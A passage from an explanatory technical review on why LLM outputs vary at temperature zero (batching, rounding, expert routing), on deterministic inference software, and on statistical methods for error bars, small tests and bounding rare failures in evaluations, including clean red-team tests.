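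| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 7.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 3.0 |

The last two columns are pass@10 and pass^10, estimated from ten runs. The paper's claim of a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance comes from the difference between Mixtral's values in these columns, 75% and 3%, but no actual run had either score. Stability is also different from accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most consistent of these models on college mathematics but had the lowest pass@10.

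Longer outputs tended to be less stable. Atil and colleagues used the models through hosted services, so they could only speculate about the cause. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs, without the time-saving techniques that services use, the outputs were deterministic. This suggested that the variation came from how the services ran the models.

### From a rounding error to a different text

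A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010.

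The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to use the GPU more efficiently. Each request requires many long sums. In a large batch, each GPU core can work on a different request and add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine their partial results, which changes the order in which the numbers are added.

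*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies batching as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero, because a request's result can depend on the other requests in its batch. In the company's tests, repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the popular explanation that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. However, multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it together with 2,047 other rows. The calculations were therefore repeatable but not batch-invariant.

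Most of these differences are too small to affect the choice of token, but they matter when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, in which Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question with greedy decoding. At step 280, one token's logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, which reversed the order of two tokens. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common for running models, adjacent values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so this difference is a single rounding step.

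After such a flip, the model's input differs at every later step, and the outputs can become very different. If one step in 1,000 has a near-tie that flips between two runs, the runs diverge within 50 tokens with probability 5% and within 1,000 tokens with probability 63%. This fits the finding that longer outputs are less stable.

Outputs can vary even when a server processes only one request at a time, as in the Qwen3-8B case. Qi and colleagues traced that variation to NVIDIA's default routine for attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens. With that routine turned off, repeated runs were identical. Reusing stored calculations can also cause variation. A server that has kept its work on the opening of a prompt from an earlier request may group the numbers differently from one that processes the whole prompt at once.

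### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave as "New York City".

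The remedy is to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In attention, for example, software often divides a long text into equal parts, and the number of parts depends on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, even when four parts of 250 would balance the work better. With such routines, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

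This made generation slower. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improvement to the attention routine reduced that to 42 seconds, which is still 62% longer than with the standard software.

The developers of SGLang and vLLM, the two main open programs for serving models, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support in SGLang later the same month, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for it. The first version for vLLM was less reliable. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) found that none of the small models it tested gave batch-invariant results, but it did not test the model for which the developers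 had claimed success.

According to an earlier version of vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the feature required recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The current version also covers older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel, and lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. It still describes the feature as a beta.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how much server load changes a model's answers. They ran the same 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems through standard SGLang three times with greedy decoding, with 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

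| Model | Problems with different text | Problems with a different answer | Accuracy at the three loads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71, 93.93, 94.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.69, 94.92, 94.62 |

In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed. The accuracy of the standard version varied by only 0.3 points, far less than the 15 points that Atil and colleagues saw on some tasks. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that GSM8K is easy for these models. Atil and colleagues also found that answers were more stable when accuracy was high, at least with worked examples in the prompt. Small differences can still matter for agents that act on a model's output. Qi and colleagues report that changing the batch shape altered the function call a model generated for 2 of 188 requests.

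How much determinism slows generation depends heavily on the workload. Xin and colleagues found that the time per output token was 1.6 to 6.3 times the standard in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers with growing queues. They were comparing these modes with their own system, Detent, which keeps the fast routines but stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes. With settings tuned to each workload, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard software.

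Other researchers avoid using special routines across the whole server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can reduce a batch's total speed by 56%, because every request in the batch must then use slower routines. The LLM-42 system generates text quickly, checks it with a fixed order of additions and redoes any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape so that the standard routines always add in the same order. BlockLock does something similar, but only for requests that need deterministic output.

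### Expert routing

Differences in the order of additions may not explain all the variation in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If the software limits how many tokens an expert can process per batch, other users' tokens may use up that limit, and the model has to send the remaining tokens to other experts or skip the expert. A request's output would then depend on the rest of the batch even if the arithmetic were exact. Rounding can also change which expert the model selects when two have nearly equal scores, which may change the logits much more than the original rounding error.

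In the Feynman experiment, batch-invariant routines removed all the variation in the outputs of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model. This is evidence against routing as an independent cause in that system, but it reveals little about services that do limit the number of tokens per expert. Batch-invariant routines would not help there, and Xin and colleagues explicitly assume for their guarantee that each output is, mathematically, a function of its own request alone. Outsiders generally cannot tell whether a closed service limits tokens per expert.

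### What a random seed fixes

A deterministic formula generates the pseudo-random numbers used for sampling. The seed sets its starting point, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed produce identical text if they also have the same input, decoding settings and logits, and use the random numbers in the same order.

Sampling with a fixed seed can also produce different outputs, because rounding can still change the logits. In the earlier example of a customer-service assistant, random numbers below 0.637 select lookup_order and those just above select escalate_case. If rounding lowers the boundary to 0.635, a draw of 0.636 selects a different token even though the seed is the same. A shift of 0.002 changes the result of one draw in 500 on average. Rounding can change a greedy choice only when the leading tokens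 are nearly tied, but it can change a seeded sample whenever the random number falls close to a boundary.

Combining a seed with batch-invariant computation can remove both sources of variation. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1 with each of three models and reproduced all of them exactly in different batches. With SGLang's deterministic mode, however, seeded outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch used temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 of their tests in which one other request used greedy decoding or top-p.

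Even with a fixed seed, outputs can also change when a provider updates the model or its software. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only a best effort at determinism. When a seed makes outputs repeatable, repeating a request with the same seed adds no information. Ten such runs count as one sample, so a tester who wants ten samples to measure reliability needs ten different seeds.

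### Which settings users can still choose

Hosted services increasingly restrict decoding settings. OpenRouter and Anthropic describe such restrictions on recent Claude models, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

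In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 16 hosted models with a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9 in March and April 2026. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither setting. Anthropic's service rejected requests that set both, so the Claude models received only the temperature. Zhou and colleagues mention no such restriction for the other models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

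These rules change from one model version to the next, so a comparison of hosted models may have to use different settings for each model. When a service does not let users set the temperature, a tester cannot request greedy decoding.

### One greedy run as a measurement

On a server without batch-invariant computation, a greedy output is one draw from a distribution that is usually narrow but unknown. The failure probability can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas in theory greedy decoding makes it exactly 0 or 1. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 outputs contained "New York City". If that counted as a failure, a tester who ran the prompt once would have had a 99.2% chance of missing it. The rate of 8 in 1,000 is also specific to the batches in that experiment and could differ on a busier or quieter server.

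Repeating the run reveals some of this variation, but repeats sent at the same moment may share similar batches. Repeats at different times of day cover more of the conditions users will meet. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, suggest that a single run might be enough for a rough estimate if the software also returns the token probabilities. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on several kinds of GPU, changed the other requests in the batch, and found that the token probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four. Differences in stability would then come mainly from output length and how often the model is uncertain.

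Fu and colleagues found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and that those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The softmax function explains much of this pattern. If a token has probability $p$ and its logit changes by a small amount $\delta$, the probability changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

For $\delta = 0.125$, this change is 0.031 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.000125 at $p = 0.001$. The second change is tiny in absolute terms but is an eighth of the token's probability. Numerical variation can therefore also affect estimates of rare failures at higher temperatures, although increases and decreases may partly cancel over many samples.

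Two providers can have different distributions even if they run the same open model with the same settings. Their GPUs, number formats and software may differ, and so may the order in which they apply temperature and truncation. When two tokens are nearly tied, one provider could then always choose the first and the other always the second, and repeating the prompt at only one provider would not reveal this. Deterministic software guarantees identical outputs only within one installation, so it doesn't remove differences between providers. On GSM8K, Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode each gave the same text for Qwen3-30B-A3B at the two higher loads. But their accuracies were 94.16% and 93.63%, so they must have answered some problems differently.

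## Error bars for scores from repeated generations since 2024

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of prompts and outputs, so repeating the test would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the score over many repetitions of the whole test. For a large test, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that about 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

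Most published scores come without error bars. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations are experiments and showed how to analyse them with standard methods from other sciences.

### Prompts and outputs as sources of error

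Suppose a test has $m$ prompts, drawn at random from a large population, and $r$ outputs for each prompt. If $p$ is a prompt's success probability, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\text{E}[p(1-p)]}{r}\right).$$

Here $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance between prompts and $\text{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the variance within prompts, as in the earlier example of the even and uneven systems. More outputs per prompt reduce only the part due to within-prompt variance, while more prompts reduce both parts.

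Miller works through the case where success probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, which gives $\text{Var}(p) = 1/12$ and $\text{E}[p(1-p)] = 1/6$. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are:

| Outputs per prompt | For new prompts of the same kind | For these 100 prompts only | If all outputs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
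| 10 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| No limit | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

With ten outputs per prompt, the variance of the mean score for new prompts is 0.001. A single independent output has a variance of 0.25, so the 1,000 outputs estimate the mean as precisely as 250 independent ones would. Using 1,000 different prompts with one output each would cut the standard error from 0.032 to 0.016.

Which column to use depends on the claim. The claim that a model is good at mathematics covers problems outside the benchmark, so its error bar should include both parts of the variance. Only the output part counts when the set of prompts is fixed, as it is for a developer who reruns the same benchmark or a company whose software only ever sends the same 100 prompts.

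Treating all outputs as independent gives the wrong error bar in both cases. In the example with ten outputs per prompt, the error bar is half as wide as it should be for new prompts and about 20% too wide for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues found larger errors in real data from five runs on each of 99 recent programming problems. For the median model, the interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set.

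Both correct versions are easy to calculate. For new prompts, the tester averages the outputs for each prompt, takes the standard deviation of the $m$ averages and divides it by $\sqrt{m}$. This includes both parts of the variance and works even with one output per prompt. For a fixed set, the tester needs at least two outputs per prompt. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed success rate on prompt $i$, the estimated variance of the score is

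$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{r-1}.$$

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to shrink the error bar. Suppose the probability of a correct answer on a true/false test at temperature 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns every probability above 0.5 into 1 and every other one into 0. This removes the variation between outputs but triples $\text{Var}(p)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 questions, the standard error for new questions is then 0.050, the same as for one sampled answer per question, and repeats no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the probabilities are uniform between 1/3 and 1.

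When the answer is a single token, Miller suggests reading the probability of the correct token directly, which has the same effect as unlimited repeats. This doesn't work when the model reasons in text before answering.

### How much repeating helps

The largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance for new prompts is

$$1 + \frac{\text{E}[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}.$$

With uniform success probabilities the factor is 3, so unlimited repeats would make the interval 42% narrower. Zhou and colleagues measured much smaller factors on their programming problems, ranging from 1.05 to 1.71 across 14 models, with a median of 1.34. At that median, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14%. They left two other models out of this summary because the settings for those two were inconsistent.

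Repeated runs helped little because most problems were either easy or impossible for a given model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, which left few problems where another run could change the result. Repeats would probably be more useful at a temperature higher than the 0.3 used, or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

The best number of repeats also depends on cost. If writing and checking a new prompt costs $c_p$ and generating an output costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget has

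$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{E}[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

If obtaining a prompt takes as many resources as generating 50 outputs, the best number of outputs per prompt is 10 when success probabilities are uniformly distributed, and about 4 with the measured variance ratio of 0.28. If new prompts take no resources to obtain, one output per prompt is always best. The exact number matters little. If each prompt took ten times the resources assumed in a design with five outputs per prompt, keeping five would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

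Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) used far more repeats in *One Run Is Not Enough*, putting each of 41 university data science questions to OpenAI models 100 times. With GPT-4o at temperature 1, scores varied most on medium-difficulty questions about charts and hard questions about supervised learning. They compare a single run on these questions to a coin toss. Some aspects of an answer were also much less stable than others. On one regression question, GPT models were accurate in 92% of runs, but in 51% they failed to address the p-values, which measure statistical significance. The runs date from March to June 2025, and Ni and colleagues do not claim that newer models are equally unstable.

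Running each question 100 times estimates its success probability with a standard error of at most 0.05, which is useful for studying individual questions but inefficient for measuring average performance. If success probabilities are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions, 100 runs on each of 41 questions estimate average performance on new questions with a standard error of 0.046. Using the same number of outputs for 10 runs on each of 410 questions reduces the standard error to 0.016.

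Leaderboards have often used a single run. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, criticised this practice and re-evaluated eight models on the AI4Math benchmark to find how many runs a reliable conclusion needs. The variance formula gives no universal answer, because a number of runs that is more than enough for problems a model almost always or almost never solves may be too small for problems of medium difficulty.

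### Prompts that share a source

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Reading tests break this assumption when they include several questions about the same passage, because one misreading of the passage may make all the answers wrong. Tests that include the same question in several languages also break it.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. Let $s_i$ be the score on question $i$ and $\bar s$ the average over all $n$ questions. The tester adds up the deviations $s_i - \bar s$ within each cluster, which is a group of related questions, and then squares the totals:

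$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{cluster}}(s_i-\bar s)\right)^2.$$

Unrelated deviations within a cluster tend to cancel, leaving the standard error close to the ordinary one, but deviations in the same direction add up and make it larger. In Miller's tests on Anthropic models, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. Repeated outputs to one prompt also form a cluster, which is why 1,000 of them can give only as much precision as 250 independent outputs.

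For clusters of equal size $v$, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$1 + (v-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. With 100 questions in 20 groups of five and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 3, so the test is about as precise as 33 independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu generated 64 answers per problem with a small open model, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems with 16 answers each, varying the number of templates but keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same. The method in the last column is a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole templates from the test data many times and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting scores.

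| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

Ordinary intervals kept almost the same width in every row, although the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. Resampling templates helped, but ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. SWE-bench Verified takes its software issues from 12 code repositories. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository, resampling repositories gave intervals with zero coverage, because every resample contained only that repository and so showed no variation between repositories.

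To fill this gap, Qiu estimated $\rho$ from outside the test, using other questions or other systems' public results, and widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 93–98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with several variants per template and to 94–95% on the concentrated SWE-bench designs. This correction worked less well for pass@16, where coverage was still as low as 76%.

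How much a shared source matters varies by benchmark. The correlation between questions from the same source was about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic templates but typically only 0.03 for SWE-bench repositories. Taking 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, making the test about as precise as one with 26 randomly chosen tasks.

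### Comparing two models

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones difficult. A paired comparison makes use of this by calculating the difference between the models' scores on each question and then the standard error of the average difference. With $r$ outputs per question from each model, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)+\frac{\text{E}[p_A(1-p_A)]+\text{E}[p_B(1-p_B)]}{r}\right).$$

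If both models have uniform success probabilities with a correlation of 0.5, $\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)$ is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. For an unpaired comparison, with different questions for each model, it is 1/6. Miller's paper gives 1/9 for the paired case, an arithmetical error that also affects its example of how many questions a test needs. To detect a difference of 3 percentage points with a probability of 80% at the usual 5% significance level, when there is no variation between outputs, a test needs 727 questions rather than the 969 given in the paper.

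Variation between outputs raises this number considerably:

| Outputs per question and model | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed per model, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,634 | 4,361 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 1,745 |
| No limit | 727 | 1,454 |

With one output per question, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by only 17%, because most of the noise comes from sampling the outputs, which is done separately for each model. With ten outputs per question, the reduction is 42%. Repeated outputs are therefore more useful in a paired comparison than when measuring a single model.

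Even so, a test with about a hundred problems often can't rank similar models. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons on their 99 problems but could not statistically separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking, including those among the top three models.

### Small tests

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this. Four intervals are common for $s$ successes in $n$ independent outputs, with $\hat p = s/n$:

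- The **Wald interval** uses the bell curve directly: $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$.
- The **Wilson interval** contains every value $p$ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, using the standard error that $p$ itself implies, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.
- The **Clopper–Pearson interval** contains every $p$ for which a result at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5% or more, and so does a result at least as low.
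- The **Beta posterior interval** starts from the assumption that every $p$ is equally plausible. After the test, the plausible values follow a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s+1$, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

For 19 successes in 20, they give:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.854 | 1.046 |
| Wilson | 0.764 | 0.991 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.751 | 0.999 |
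| Beta posterior | 0.762 | 0.988 |

The Wald interval includes impossible values above 1, and its lower end is about 9 percentage points higher than Wilson's. If all 20 outputs were successes, the Wald interval would have zero width. So would the bootstrap interval, because the bootstrap redraws from the observed outputs with replacement and could only draw successes.

These failures are common when a system is reliable. With 15 independent outputs, the binomial distribution gives the following exact coverage for intervals that claim 95%:

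| True success probability | Wald | Bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 79% | 78% | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.98 | 26% | 26% | 96% | 99.7% | 96% |

If the true success probability is 0.98, there is a 74% chance that all 15 outputs succeed, in which case the Wald and bootstrap intervals contain only the value 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary.

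In simulations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson or Beta posterior interval. Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method, though, because the true accuracies came from the distribution it assumes, which guarantees the right average coverage. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the bell-curve ones.

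Arawjo tested many more methods for 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and samples from real benchmarks. The results were built into the software package evalstats, which uses the Wilson interval for success rates. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items because nearly all of them were too narrow. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached the right coverage for scores on a scale but became wider than necessary as tests grew.

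For paired comparisons of successes and failures, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It uses the number of questions that only model A got right, $a$, and the number that only model B got right, $b$. It adds 1 to each count and 2 to the total number of questions, then applies the usual formula for a difference. If $a = 12$ and $b = 5$ on 100 questions, the adjusted difference is 13/102 − 6/102, or 6.9 points. The interval runs from −1.4 to 15.1 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better. In the evalstats simulations, this method had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed.

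The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals still assume independent outputs. They suit 20 outputs to a single prompt, or one output for each of 20 unrelated prompts, but not a pool of 200 outputs made up of ten for each of 20 prompts. Arawjo's package has a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but the paper leaves its validation to later work.

### Scores from a model judge

An error bar for judged outputs also has to account for the judge's mistakes. Testers often compare a language model's labels with a few human ones, report high agreement, and then analyse the model's labels as if people had written them. Arawjo found that this can produce many false positives. For several common measures of agreement on five-point ratings, the risk was highest at agreement levels of 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A judge with high agreement can still have a small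 but consistent bias in favour of one system, and with many judged outputs, that bias can look statistically significant.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. In its simplest form, the corrected score is the judge's average over all outputs plus the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the outputs that both labelled. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,000 outputs. On another 100 random outputs, it passes 8 that people fail and fails 2 that people pass. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate is 84%. Its standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the 100 human labels alone. The judge's 1,000 labels therefore add some precision, but much less than 1,000 human labels would.

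### Hierarchical models

Many tests cover several kinds of task, with only a few prompts for each kind. Analysing each kind separately gives very wide intervals, while pooling all the data hides the differences between kinds. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each kind's success probability as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data.

If the success probabilities of different task types follow a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2, their average is 0.8. A type with 2 successes in 5 then gets an estimate of (2 + 8)/(5 + 10) = 0.67 instead of 0.40. With 20 successes in 50, the estimate would be 28/60 = 0.47. The less data a task type has, the more its estimate moves from its own success rate towards the average. A full analysis also treats the two parameters as uncertain and includes that uncertainty in its intervals.

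This approach also works for questions that share a passage and for repeated outputs to one prompt. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with clustered questions, a hierarchical model was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size. It had an advantage here too, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model.

HiBayES, a framework for evaluating language models, fits hierarchical models to test results and uses priors that assume little previous knowledge. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe HiBayES as a predecessor of their method, HIP-LLM, which makes three main changes.

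HIP-LLM weights the results by an operational profile, which is how often users are expected to request each kind of task. It also replaces the single prior with a set of plausible priors and reports the resulting range of estimates. For 19 successes in 20, a Beta(5, 5) prior gives an average success probability of 0.80, while a Beta(9, 1) prior gives 0.93. With 190 successes in 200, the range narrows to 0.93–0.95.

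Finally, HIP-LLM can predict the probability that a given number of future tasks will all succeed. After 19 successes in 20 and a uniform prior, the chance of ten more successes in a row is

$$\frac{20}{22}\times\frac{21}{23}\times\dots\times\frac{29}{31} = 0.45.$$

Raising the observed rate of 0.95 to the tenth power would give 0.60, but this does not account for the possibility that the true rate is lower. The prediction is for ten new tasks, not for repeated attempts at one task as in pass^k.

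These results depend on assumptions that may not be testable with the available data. HIP-LLM treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent, but shares information between related subdomains such as Python and C++. It assumes that each task is drawn independently from the operational profile and starts in a fresh session, so it does not apply to agents that carry memory from one task to the next. A hierarchical model also assumes that its groups are similar enough for data from one to improve the estimates for another. If a task type has only a few prompts and fails for a reason that the others don't share, the model will move its estimate towards theirs and make it look safer than it is.

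### Choosing a method

| Design | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Many outputs to one prompt, or one output for each of a few dozen unrelated prompts | Wilson or Beta posterior interval |
| Several outputs per prompt, claim about new prompts | Standard error of the prompt averages; a hierarchical model if there are few prompts |
| Several outputs per prompt, claim about these prompts only | Standard error from the variation within prompts |
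| Related prompts from many sources | Clustered standard errors |
| Related prompts from only a few sources | More sources, or an ordinary interval widened using earlier results |
| Two models on the same prompts | Paired differences; Bonett–Price for single outputs on a small test |
| Many task types with little data each | Hierarchical model, with a check of how much the prior matters |

A tester who doesn't know how many repeats to run can start with a small pilot. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate the largest factor by which repeats could reduce the variance on the other half. The estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1.3, where adding prompts is usually more useful than repeating them, from a factor of 3, where repeats can help a great deal.

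## What a test with few or no failures proves

Many safety tests end with no failures. The observed failure rate is then zero, but a system that fails once in 1,000 outputs would also pass most tests of a few hundred outputs. A clean result can still rule out failure rates above a certain level, which is simple to calculate.

### The rule of three

If each output fails independently with probability $p$, all $n$ outputs are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely:

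$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation 3/n comes from taking logarithms, since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 300 clean outputs, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%. For 10, they are 26% and 30%, so the approximation is slightly too cautious in small tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation to surgeons for more than 30 patients. The bound is one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

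Doctors had discussed the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, but it is best known from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. If the two agents were equally risky, the chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients would still be 78%.

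A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean outputs. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true rate of 0.5%, which meets the requirement, produces 299 clean outputs only 22% of the time. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A tester who wants to allow one failure can plan for 473 outputs instead.

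The bound applies to one kind of failure chosen in advance. If a tester checks the same 299 outputs for 100 kinds of failure, each with a true rate of 1%, about five kinds will not appear. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) studies bounds that hold for all unseen outcomes at once. The simplest way to get such a bound is to divide the 5% chance of error by the number of kinds. With 100 kinds, this raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.6/n, so 300 outputs with no failures show only that each rate is below about 2.5%.

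### The cost of measuring a rare failure

Estimating a failure rate takes many more outputs than bounding it, because the estimate needs actual failures to count. In $n$ independent outputs, the expected number of failures is $np$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Dividing one by the other gives the relative standard error of plain sampling:

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

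Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, whatever the rate. At a failure rate of $p = 0.0001$, that means a million outputs. For a 95% chance of being within 10% of the true rate, the tester needs about 3.8 million. If the model fails once in a million outputs, a 10% relative standard error takes 100 million outputs. Importance sampling can reduce these numbers by drawing failures more often and reweighting them.

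### Clean red-team tests

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur, who works at a security firm's research group, APIsec Research Labs, defines the false-certification probability as the chance that a system with a given failure rate shows no failures in a test. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest test Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

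| True failure rate | No failures in 520 prompts | No failures in 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
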